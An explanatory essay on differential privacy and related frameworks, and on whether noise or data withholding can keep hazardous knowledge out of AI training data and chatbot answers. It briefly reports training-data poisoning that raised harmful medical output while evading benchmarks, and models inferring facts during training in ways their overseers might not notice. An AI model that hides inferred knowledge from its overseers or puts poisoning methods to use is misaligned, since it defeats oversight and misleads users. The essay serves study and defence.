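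The Census Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy* reports that internal work in 2017 found the 2010 protections could no longer withstand such an attack. Bureau researchers claimed they could rebuild the records, match them with an accurate outside file of names, and reidentify 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

Muralidhar (2022) disputes that figure in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. He argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each attaches different identities to the records. This objection is serious for any block where many sets of records fit the tables, but it does not apply where only one does. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) put a replication archive online for *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on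 the 2010 U.S. Census*, and Bureau policy allowed journal editors and referees to check the calculations on the confidential data.

For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau replaced swapping with TopDown, a differentially private system. *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives the budget for the redistricting data as ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for housing. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formal worst-case guarantee rules out very little. But that budget covers all the redistricting tables together, and the limit on what any one table can reveal is tighter.

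Critics objected to the loss of accuracy. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) tested the new system on redistricting and voting-rights analysis and warned of significant effects in local cases. Swapping had left every block's total and voting-age populations unchanged, as *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census* (2022) points out, but TopDown adds noise to both. These totals matter more than most other figures because districts need nearly equal populations and governments distribute federal money by population.

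The Bureau had several replies. It never added noise to the state totals that determine seats in the House of Representatives, as it confirmed in a press release (Census Bureau, 2021). *Modernizing Privacy Protections for the 2020 Census* (Census Bureau, 2021) said that the redistricting data met accuracy criteria developed after discussions with the people who draw districts and with the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. After public comment that spring, the Bureau also raised the privacy budget and used most of the increase for total population and for race and ethnicity in areas larger than a block.

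It also argued that the critics had compared TopDown's output with published 2010 figures that were themselves distorted. The Census Bureau's *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* notes that some of the differences came from swapping. This is a fair point about race and ethnicity, but not about block totals, which swapping did not change. The two methods also distort data differently. *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census* (2025) found that swapping biases a common estimate of how racial groups vote. Earlier work had found that differential privacy biases it too, but apparently in the opposite direction.

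The accuracy objection has since become policy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" from all new statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening (rounding figures or merging categories) and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban covers swapping as well as differential privacy, and that coarsening may reduce detail for small areas and groups. The 2020 data already published will not change.

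Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, replies that merged categories can still expose a single business. She imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottler. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The agency publishes only totals that cover two firms: 17 employees in brewing, 15 in the publicly owned firms and 12 in South Bend. Adding 17 and 15 counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the 12 employees in South Bend leaves 20, so the North Bend brewery has 10. The fundamental law also applies to totals like these, which are exact answers.

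### What a budget would require of a chatbot

Suppose a public chatbot answers questions from a confidential database and adds enough noise to limit the privacy loss from each answer to ε = 0.1. If the operator allows a total ε of 10 per user, each user can get 100 answers under the basic rule and about 216 under the advanced rule. These are lifetime limits, and a daily message cap would not enforce them because the user still has yesterday's answers. A limit on how much a model's answers may reveal about a dangerous subject would also require a running lifetime total for each user.

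The operator would also have to know who is asking. If an email address is enough to open an account, someone with 50 addresses has 50 budgets. Checking identity documents would stop that, but honest users would give up some privacy, and different people could still share their results. Dwork and colleagues treat colluding analysts as a single analyst, and the operator has to do the same when applying the composition rules. Under the basic rule, a thousand verified users with a budget of 10 each have a combined budget of 10,000.

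To guarantee protection against users who pool their answers, an operator therefore needs a single budget for all users. To keep a million answers within a total ε of 10, even the advanced rule allows only about ε = 0.0015 per answer, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 950 to a simple count. One heavy user could also use up the budget for everyone else. The operator could instead assume that at most, say, 20 people will cooperate and set the budget for groups of that size, but the guarantee would no longer hold if 21 people cooperated.

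The operator doesn't need to count questions if it uses the whole budget once, before anyone asks anything. If it adds the noise during training and the model never consults the raw records again, every later answer is post-processing and uses no more of the budget, however many accounts people open. But the model is then a kind of noisy table, so it cannot give accurate answers to every question about the records.

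## Which conclusions differential privacy does not hide

Differential privacy limits what a release can reveal about any one record, but its designers meant it to allow conclusions about people in general. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a certain man smokes may now raise his premiums. The man may also benefit, if the finding prompts him to quit. Either way, other people can conclude more about his health than before, and they could do so even if he had stayed out of the study.

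Suppose the study followed 5,000 smokers and 700 of them, including this man, developed lung cancer, a rate of 14%. Without his record, the rate would be 699 out of 4,999, or 13.98%. Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 typically moves the rate by about 0.06 percentage points, which obscures whether he took part but barely changes the finding. An insurer who had put a smoker's risk at 5% will now put it at 14%, raising the odds by a factor of 3.1. That exceeds the factor of 1.65 that ε = 0.5 allows, but it doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee only limits the difference between releases with and without his record. Both releases would have raised the insurer's odds by almost the same amount, so Dwork and Roth don't count the insurer's conclusion as a leak of the man's information.

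### A stronger goal that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. The smoking study fails this test. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) proved that essentially every useful release fails it too.

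Suppose a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to work out her height, even if Gross isn't in it. The remark on its own reveals very little.

The proof generalizes this. A useful release must give analysts answers they could not have predicted, and those answers can serve as an encryption key. Suppose the answers reduce to the random bits 0110 and a person's secret is 1011. An informant who knows both writes a note with a 1 wherever the two strings differ, which gives 1101. The note alone is useless, because each of the 16 possible secrets is as likely as before. Anyone who also has the release can rebuild the key and read the secret. If the release is noisy, the informant can use an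 error-correcting code, which lets the reader recover the key from slightly wrong answers. Only noise heavy enough to make the answers useless would prevent this.

Dwork and Naor concede that such an adversary is "arguably contrived", since the informant already knows the secret and could have published it. The theorem still matters because it shows that the curator cannot promise absolute privacy by adding noise, unless the noise destroys the data's value. Encryption can keep a comparable promise because the intended reader has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. With a statistical database, the analyst and the adversary may be the same person reading the same answers. The honest and malicious users of a public chatbot may also be the same person. Differential privacy makes only a relative promise, which is to limit the extra risk that comes from being in the data.

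### Facts that many records share

Even the relative promise can mean less than it seems to, because the inequality in the definition holds for any data, but what it implies about a person depends on how the data arose. In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala criticised the popular claim that differential privacy protects people without any assumptions about the data.

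Suppose Bob lives in a household of ten, and a disease is so contagious that either everyone there has it or nobody does. The true count for the household is 0 or 10. With ε = 0.5, an observer who picks whichever is nearer to the noisy published count will be wrong only about 4% of the time. The noise protects Bob's record, since removing that record would only change a count of 10 to 9. But the other nine records still reveal whether he has the disease. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, point out that if one infected person could have affected everyone in a dataset, the only risk-free comparison is with an empty dataset. Making a release look the same as one from an empty dataset would make it useless.

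Exact statistics from an earlier release can tie records together in the same way. Suppose an agency has published the exact differences between the case counts of 100 towns, and then releases a noisy count for each town at ε = 0.5. An observer can adjust each noisy count by the known difference to get an estimate of the first town's count. The average of these 100 estimates has a typical error of 0.28, so rounding it has about a 92% chance of giving the first town's exact count, and the known differences then give all the others. The total ε of the noisy counts is still 0.5, because each person lives in one town.

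Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that nobody can offer both privacy and usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose. To protect privacy no matter how the data arose, a release would have to look nearly the same for any two datasets, even ones with nothing in common.

The definition does give some protection to groups. As with the customer who wrote 50 messages, the limit for a fact that k records support is e^(kε). With ε = 2, it grows as follows:

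| Records that support the fact | kε | Largest change in odds | A 1% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ×7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | ×55 | 36% |
| 5 | 10 | ×22,000 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 20 | ×485 million | 99.99998% |

These are upper limits, so a particular release may reveal much less, but with ten records there is no useful guarantee. Dwork and Naor expected the protection to "disintegrate" as groups grow.

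### Hazardous knowledge in training data

When a developer trains a language model with differential privacy, the records are usually documents or passages of text. Suppose one obscure web page contains a recipe for a toxin, and a model trained without the page would have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the recipe. With ε = 2, and leaving δ aside, training on the page can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a billion. If the training data contains ten copies of the page, the limit rises to about 49%.

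The guarantee of differential privacy does not stop a model from learning a hazardous method that hundreds of papers describe, or that a competent chemist could derive from textbook principles, just as it does not hide the link between smoking and cancer. Noise may make a model learn such facts more slowly.

The developer could choose a much smaller ε, such as 0.002 per document, which would keep the factor at 7.4 for any fact that 1,000 documents support. But the noise affects all subjects, so the model would have just as much trouble learning any harmless fact that 1,000 documents or fewer support. Alternatively, the developer could treat all the documents about the hazardous method as one record, but that requires finding them, and it is then better to delete them. A model trained without those documents cannot depend on them, which amounts to ε = 0 for that set and adds no noise to anything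 else. However, the model could still learn whatever follows from the remaining documents.

### Facts that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can learn facts that no training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents about five places with code names such as City 50337. Each document gave only a distance or a compass direction between one of these places and another place, usually a known city at least 2,000 km away. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. The models could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish an average probability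 of 57%.

The researchers shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km either way and rounded it to the nearest 100 km, so that it would not match figures the models had already memorised. The typical error was about 115 km before rounding. But the documents compared each place with 500 cities, and someone who combined that many distances could locate it to within roughly 10 km. This is averaging again, although here the repeated measurements are scattered over thousands of documents and the model combines them during training.

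In another task, each document recorded a single coin flip, and the models had to work out whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. One flip is very weak evidence, since heads favours 80% over 70% by a factor of only 1.14. Getting the answer right 90% of the time takes at least 122 flips. All the models leaned towards 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin leaned further. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A conclusion like this would survive differentially private noise, because it doesn't depend on any single record. With ε = 0.5, a noisy count of heads in 1,000 flips would still easily distinguish 700 from 800.

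The models made these inferences during training. When the researchers instead included up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and did not let it reason in writing, it did no better than the baseline on the city and coin tasks. A developer who reads the documents one by one, or watches what the model writes, might therefore never see the inference.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers used narrow, purpose-built datasets, while real training data contain much that is irrelevant. They also chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. When the models had to identify a mixture of two mathematical functions, they beat the baseline but still did poorly. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the far more complex inferences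 that would matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, and today's models are much stronger than either.

Later work has found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain new observations, and notes that models can describe a behaviour they have been trained to show without having read a description of it. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that are consistent with other training data than from sources that conflict with it. If so, planting false documents about a dangerous subject may work poorly wherever the truth can be inferred from the rest of the data.

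A model that knows something its developer tried to remove may have read it in an unlikely place rather than inferred it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), early language models sometimes picked up knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, and unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents. Reading cannot explain the model's knowledge of the cities, because the code names were random and the documents contained only distances and directions.

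### Naming the secret in advance

If the trouble is that differential privacy protects records and not conclusions, a curator could try to state which conclusion to protect. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a framework for this called Pufferfish. As Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, set out, the curator has to specify:

- the secrets, such as "Alice has flu" and "Alice does not have flu"
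- the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart
- a class of probability distributions, Θ, each of which is a belief that an adversary might hold about how the data arose.

A mechanism M then satisfies the definition if, for every pair of secrets sᵢ and sⱼ, every distribution θ in Θ and every output w,

Pr[M(X) = w | sᵢ, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | sⱼ, θ]

This looks like differential privacy, except that both the dataset X and the noise are random. The comparison therefore includes everything that Alice's flu implies about other people's records. For an adversary whose belief is in Θ, the output can change the odds between the two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε.

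Differential privacy can be described as a special case of Pufferfish privacy in two ways. Song and colleagues treat each person's value as a secret and let Θ contain only distributions in which people are independent. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) allows every distribution, but its secrets are whole datasets and it pairs only neighbouring ones, so in effect the adversary already knows every record but one. Bob's household fits neither description, because his family's infections depend on his and the observer doesn't know them beforehand.

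Song and colleagues also gave the first general method for setting the noise. Suppose Alice and three friends are in close contact, and a curator wants to publish how many of the four have flu. From one assumed distribution, the curator can calculate how likely each total is with and without Alice's flu:

| Number with flu | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Alice is healthy | 20% | 22.5% | 50% | 7.5% | 0% |
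| If Alice has flu | 0% | 7.5% | 50% | 22.5% | 20% |

The curator then works out how far probability must move to turn one row into the other. With the best arrangement, no probability moves more than two places, so Laplace noise with a scale of 2/ε is enough. Ordinary differential privacy would use 1/ε, which is too little to hide Alice's flu, while group privacy for all four would use 4/ε. Song and colleagues proved that their method never needs more noise than group privacy. It can need far less when many records are only loosely related, as with a week of readings from one person's activity tracker. But comparing distributions for every pair of secrets and every belief can take an impractical amount of computing.

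### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

Pufferfish can also protect a secret that belongs to no individual. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) uses it to protect either a property of a particular dataset or a property of the process that generated the data. A hospital might want to hide what share of its patients have a certain disease, even if the share in the general population is public. Or a company might want to publish results from chemical trials without revealing whether it added some compound with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. Hiding a dangerous recipe is much more like hiding these properties than like hiding one record.

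Group privacy does not help here, because changing such a property can mean changing every record, and the privacy bound for k records is kε. With 1,000 trials and ε = 0.5, that bound would be 500, which is too loose to be useful. Deleting the sensitive column is not enough either. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that used models to infer properties the developers had censored, which was possible because other columns were correlated with those properties.

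For a property of a particular dataset, the curator names the sensitive attribute, the values to keep indistinguishable and the distributions that might have produced the data. Let Δ be the largest difference that the secret makes to the expected answer, and V the smallest natural variance of the answer once the secret is fixed. If the answer then follows a bell curve, Gaussian noise with this variance is enough:

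σ² = (cΔ/ε)² − V, where c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

Natural variance counts towards the protection because it already blurs the answer. Suppose a company wants to publish how many grams of product its trials made, but hide whether it used a certain additive in most of them or only a few. If this changes the expected amount by 1 gram, ε is 0.5 and δ is one in a million, the total standard deviation has to be at least cΔ/ε, or about 10.6 grams. If the natural standard deviation is 8 grams, the company has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 7 grams. If it is 11 grams, the company can publish the exact figure.

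The formula addresses one of the main complaints about differential privacy, because it adds no noise to conclusions unrelated to the secret. If the additive makes no difference to the amount of product, Δ is zero and so is the noise. But if it changes the amount by 10 grams, the noise rises to about 106. Δ in effect measures how closely the useful answer is tied to the secret, and when it is large, the answer can be released only with a lot of noise. Advertising has the same problem, according to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), which applies attribute privacy to measurements of audiences and finds that any minimally useful system will reveal something new about them.

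### Adversaries who know more than the curator assumed

These guarantees depend on the choice of Θ. If Θ is too narrow, a real adversary may hold a belief outside it, and if it includes every distribution, the no-free-lunch result applies again. Song and colleagues worked out how much the guarantee weakens when the adversary's belief is outside Θ but close to a distribution in it. Suppose that, once each secret is fixed, the adversary's probabilities for all possible datasets are within a factor of r of those under one distribution in Θ. The limit on the change in odds then grows from e^ε to r²e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the limit rises from 1.65 to 6.6 if r = 2, and to 165 if r = 10. If the adversary can rule out a dataset that every distribution in Θ allows, this result gives no limit.

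Unlike differential privacy's bound, this one depends on how clever the adversary is. The company may never have considered what someone would believe after discovering that a by-product reveals the additive. To hide which of two reactions yields a toxic compound, a developer would have to describe how each possibility would show up in the rest of the chemical literature and cover every belief that a capable chemist or AI model might hold about it. That is feasible for a table with a few columns, but nobody has such a description for a language model's training data.

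Pufferfish guarantees can also fail when a mechanism runs more than once, because they do not always add up as privacy budgets do. Bai and colleagues constructed an extreme case. Suppose the secret is whether Bob has cancer, and a mechanism publishes two complete datasets, one in which he has it and one in which he doesn't. One dataset is real, and the mechanism draws the other at random from the assumed distribution. A single release does not change the odds that Bob has cancer, so ε is zero. If the mechanism runs again, the real dataset reappears, most likely with a different random one, so the observer can tell which is real and learns everybody's record.

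This mechanism satisfies the definition, though no sensible curator would use it. Bai and colleagues proved that ruling out such collapses requires extra conditions, in the form of inequalities like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting from a differentially private mechanism and choosing its ε according to how strongly the secret influences the rest of the data. A secret that appears in thousands of documents again requires a very small ε for each document.

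## Noise chosen to hide one conclusion and keep another

Attribute privacy sets the amount of noise according to how much a secret changes one particular answer. Information theorists have studied a broader problem, in which the publisher also chooses what to release. Suppose a laboratory has data X, which is related to both a useful quantity U and a secret S. It wants to compute a release Y from X, with or without noise, that reveals a lot about U and little about S.

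The usual measure of both amounts is mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from seeing another. Uncertainty here means entropy, H. For a quantity that is "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The mutual information between the secret and the release is

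I(S; Y) = H(S) − H(S | Y)

where H(S | Y) is the average uncertainty about S that remains after somebody has seen Y. If Y has no bearing on S, the mutual information is zero. If Y gives S away completely, it equals H(S). The laboratory therefore needs a rule for computing Y that makes I(S; Y) as small as possible while keeping I(U; Y) above some chosen level.

### The privacy funnel

In *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel* (2014), Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues studied the version in which the useful quantity is X itself, and called this problem the privacy funnel. X might be a woman's age, gender and education, which she is willing to tell a company, and S her income, which she doesn't want it to work out. The privacy funnel reverses the information bottleneck, an older data compression technique that keeps as little of X as possible while preserving a set amount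 of information about S.

*Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) treats the privacy funnel and the information bottleneck as opposite edges of one region. Among all the rules that preserve a given amount of information about X, the funnel finds the one that reveals the least about S, and the bottleneck finds the one that reveals the most.

The exact optimum is usually hard to compute, so Makhdoumi and colleagues adapted an approximate method from the bottleneck. It starts with the exact data and merges two values at a time, such as two age bands. Each step makes the merge that reduces the leak most, and the process stops when any further merge would remove too much information. They tried it on US census data from 1994, with age and income bracket as the secret, and also searched for the leakiest rules. They warned that a carelessly chosen rule could leak any amount between the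 two extremes. Merging values coarsens the data without adding noise, so a good solution to this problem may contain no randomness.

### Two cases

Suppose a dataset lists the price and toxicity of some compounds, and the two are unrelated. The publisher wants to share the prices because they are useful, but keep the toxicity secret. Releasing the exact prices and withholding the toxicity column would reveal nothing about toxicity. Adding noise would only make the prices less accurate.

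Now suppose the useful quantity, U, is whether a compound enters the brain easily, which matters for many drugs. Half of the compounds do. The secret is whether the compound is toxic, and the two answers match for 90% of compounds. Publishing U gives 1 useful bit per compound and leaks 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about toxicity.

The publisher could flip each answer with 20% probability. The published answer is then right about U 80% of the time, which leaves 0.28 bits of useful information. It matches toxicity when both links hold or both fail, which has probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so it still leaks 0.17 bits. The noise removes 72% of the useful information but only 67% of the leak.

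Flipping leaks the most of any way to keep 0.28 useful bits in this example, according to a formula from Asoodeh and Calmon. Results in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints* (Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) imply that the least leaky way is to publish the true U for a random 28% of compounds and a blank for the rest. The leak then shrinks in exact proportion to the useful information, to 0.15 bits.

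| Rule | Useful bits | Leaked bits | Correct guesses of U | Correct guesses of S | Largest change in odds on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish U | 1 | 0.53 | 100% | 90% | ×9 |
| Flip 20% of answers | 0.28 | 0.17 | 80% | 74% | ×2.8 |
| Publish 28%, blank the rest | 0.28 | 0.15 | 64% | 61% | ×9 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | ×1 |

The columns of guesses show how little the publisher can gain by choosing the noise well. Someone who is 80% sure of U is 74% sure of S, and someone who is 60% sure of U is 58% sure of S. The adversary's advantage over guessing is always four-fifths of the honest user's, whatever rule the publisher applies to U. Noise reduces both advantages but doesn't change the ratio between them, which depends only on how often U and S match. The adversary would have 98% of the user's advantage if they matched 99% of the time, and a fifth if they matched 60% of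 the time, in which case there would be little need for noise.

A secret may also be correlated with many useful properties. Suppose a dataset has 25 properties, each of which matches toxicity 90% of the time, and the exceptions are independent. The publisher flips 20% of the answers for every property. Each published answer then matches toxicity 74% of the time, but an adversary who takes a majority vote of all 25 will be wrong only about 0.5% of the time. To prevent this, the publisher would have to add much more noise to all 25 properties.

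### When the secret can stay completely hidden

If the data takes more than two values, the publisher can sometimes hide toxicity completely and still release something useful, which was impossible in the example with one property. Suppose there are three equally common classes of compound, of which 10%, 50% and 90% are toxic. The publisher could say only whether a compound belongs to the middle class or to one of the other two. Either way, the chance that it is toxic is still 50%, so the release reveals nothing about toxicity. It keeps 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in the class labels.

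The general condition uses the list of probabilities that each value of the data gives to the possible secrets. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, state that a useful release with no leak exists exactly when these lists are linearly dependent, which means that some weighted sum of them comes to zero without every weight being zero. In the example,

(10%, 90%) − 2 × (50%, 50%) + (90%, 10%) = (0, 0)

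The condition always holds when the data has more possible values than the secret. It fails for the compounds that do or do not enter the brain, because (90%, 10%) and (10%, 90%) cannot cancel out. Rassouli and Gündüz also showed how to find the best leak-free rule by linear programming. In their example, which has four data values and a yes-or-no secret, this rule keeps 0.91 of the data's 1.75 bits.

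The publisher has to merge classes, which limits how much this helps. In the example with three classes, the release no longer separates the safest compounds from the most toxic ones, which is the distinction a drug developer would care about most.

A publisher who knows the secret for each compound can do more. In the example where U and S match for 90% of compounds, it could publish U whenever they differ, publish U one time in nine when they agree, and otherwise leave a blank. A published U is then equally likely to agree or disagree with S, so the release gives 0.2 useful bits and leaks nothing about S. Rassouli and Gündüz proved that such a leak-free rule always exists unless the secret completely determines the useful quantity. For two correlated measurements that follow bell curves, the publisher can subtract from U the part that S predicts and release the remainder. With a correlation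 of 0.8, this keeps 0.32 useful bits.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) applies the funnel to the lists of numbers that AI models use to represent words and texts. The aim is to remove one concept, such as gender, and keep as much other information as possible. If nothing about the concept remains, the surviving information is at most H(X | S), the uncertainty about X that is left once the concept S is known. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,024 equally common words, half of them male and half female. Identifying a word takes 10 bits. A program that pairs each male word with a female one and reveals only which pair a word belongs to keeps 9 bits and hides the gender.

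In controlled tests, the paper's method reached this limit, while earlier methods either left a lot of information about the concept or destroyed all the other information. The derivation assumes that every representation belongs to exactly one group and that the probabilities are known. Anyone removing a concept from a real model would have to estimate those probabilities first.

### What an average can hide

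Mutual information is an average, so it can be small even if a secret is occasionally disclosed in full. A publisher who reveals a secret fair bit one time in a hundred leaks only 0.01 bits on average. Dwork and colleagues found this kind of "lottery" unpalatable. Publishing 28% of the answers has a similar drawback, since each published answer changes the odds on toxicity by a factor of 9, while flipping never changes them by more than a factor of 2.8.

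Makhdoumi and colleagues did prove that mutual information limits every adversary whose possible losses are bounded. If L is the largest loss and I(S; Y) is in natural units (bits times 0.69), the adversary's average gain from seeing the release is at most

2√2 · L · √I(S; Y)

A leak of 0.01 bits therefore allows a gain of up to about a quarter of L, and halving that limit requires reducing the leak by a factor of four. The calculation can also fail, as a Pufferfish guarantee can, if the adversary knows of a connection that the publisher overlooked.

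### Adding noise to the dangerous part of a chemical dataset

Campbell and colleagues tested adding targeted noise to data used to train chemistry models. Each record pairs a description of a molecule with a measurement of some property. They set a threshold for the measurement and treated the records on one side as sensitive. They then added noise to only those records, trained models on the altered data and compared the predictions with the true values on each side of the threshold.

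Adding noise to the measurements has a different effect from adding it to the descriptions. Suppose toxicity rises by 2 units for each unit of some molecular feature. If the publisher adds random errors to the toxicity figures, the errors partly cancel, and a model fitted to enough records will still have a slope close to 2. If the publisher instead adds errors to the feature, with the same variance as the feature itself, the fitted slope falls to about 1. More records do not remove this bias, which statisticians call regression dilution. In a case this simple, though, anyone who knows how much noise the publisher added can correct the slope by doubling it, much as Warner's interviewer worked backwards from the survey answers.

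The researchers first fitted 100 curves to points from a cubic curve, using 25 points for each fit. Noise in the measurements made the fits vary more but left them about right on average. Noise in the inputs also pulled them away from the true curve. The second test used a multilayer perceptron (a simple neural network) and 500 synthetic records with 50 inputs each. Noise again raised the error selectively in the sensitive region, and noise in the inputs raised it more than deleting the sensitive records did.

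Only the third test used real molecules. A graph neural network, which represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, learned to predict lipophilicity, or how strongly a compound prefers an oily solvent to water. Lipophilicity was a harmless stand-in for a property like toxicity. A random number can't be added to a molecule, so the researchers replaced each sensitive molecule with a computer-generated variant and kept the original measurement. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the variants scored between 0.6 and 0.8 at the low noise level and between 0.1 and 0.2 at the high level. The researchers repeated the test with four different thresholds.

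Noise in the measurements had little effect on the network unless the threshold put much of the data in the sensitive region, in which case it raised the error. Replacing the molecules made predictions worse in the sensitive region than outside it, and the publisher could adjust the difference by choosing closer or more distant relatives. But leaving out the sensitive records worked about as well. Campbell and colleagues write that omission "does well in general" but object that the publisher cannot tune it. In the cubic test, omission also made the fits less stable on both sides of the threshold. They recommend either omitting the sensitive records or adding noise to the descriptions, with or without noise in the measurements. They call noise in the measurements alone "insufficient".

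This is a weak case for noise, because an attacker may be able to recognise the altered records. When the publisher replaces the molecules but keeps the measurements, every altered record still has a measurement on the sensitive side of the threshold. Anyone who knows or guesses the threshold can delete those records and be left with exactly the dataset that omission would have produced. Against such an attacker, noise protects no better than omission, and it may protect less well, because at the low noise level the attacker can still learn from each altered record that some fairly close relative of the listed molecule has a high value. If the property were toxicity, that would help someone searching for toxic molecules.

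Noise works better against attackers who don't notice it, but honest users may not notice it either. False data can do harm that ordinary tests miss. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment on medical language models in which replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made harmful medical output more common, without consistently lowering scores on standard benchmarks. The experiment was about sabotage, but a model trained on deliberately falsified toxicity data could mislead a pharmacist in the same way. If the publisher marks the false records to prevent this, attackers can read the marks too.

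### Where the dangerous region lies and who else has the data

The threshold depends on the true measurements, so only someone who already has them can decide which records to alter. Those measurements exist for known nerve agents, but not for new compounds like the ones Urbina's model generated.

With toxicity, U and S can be the same quantity, because a drug developer screening out poisons and an attacker looking for them need the same predictions. Any information released about U is then also information about S, so no choice of noise can hide S while preserving U.

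The noise also does not stop anyone who can find a clean copy of the data. The lipophilicity data in the experiment came originally from ChEMBL, a public database, so anyone could have downloaded the unaltered measurements. The method therefore suits data that nobody has published yet, such as a company's internal toxicity tests. Campbell and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who tries to undo the noise or combine the dataset with others, and they leave its robustness to future research.

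### Withholding data instead

More recent proposals for hazardous scientific data mostly restrict access to accurate data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 4 covers data that could teach a model what makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than the natural forms. The rules would apply to newly created data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers.

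For the most sensitive levels, they recommend trusted research environments. Approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only outputs that pass a check can leave. This is a user-dependent ceiling, because approved scientists can work with exact figures while the public gets none. The proposal also includes false records, but only to detect breaches. A decoy might describe a protein that could never fold, and opening it would be a sign of a possible breach. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that decoys need careful design so that legitimate researchers do not use them by accident.

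Chemists already withhold some material in this way. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026), a study on preventing the chemical misuse of language models, archived its datasets under restricted access, with each request reviewed individually. It left out the raw operational questions and answers and the templates for evading safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what biological models can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models whose developers left out viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2, which models genomes, did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. But when some of the same researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting other human viral sequences and variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.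 *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) likewise found that, despite data filtering, attackers may be able to recover harmful abilities through fine-tuning and probing. Withholding data therefore protects an open-weight model only if attackers cannot get the data elsewhere, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues want to control it at the source.

In setting their levels, they also assume that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the corresponding ability. They think laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important, because it is hard to predict how easily a virus spreads from its genome alone. But they point out that several models already predict viral fitness using only sequences, and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

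## The accuracy cost of training a language model with noise

A developer who can't find every dangerous document could leave the training data unchanged and add noise to the gradients instead. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It limits how much each record can contribute to a training step, then adds Gaussian noise.

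### One training step

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give a general form of the algorithm. With N records and an intended batch size of B, training goes as follows:

1. The software draws a random batch, which each record enters with probability B/N.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
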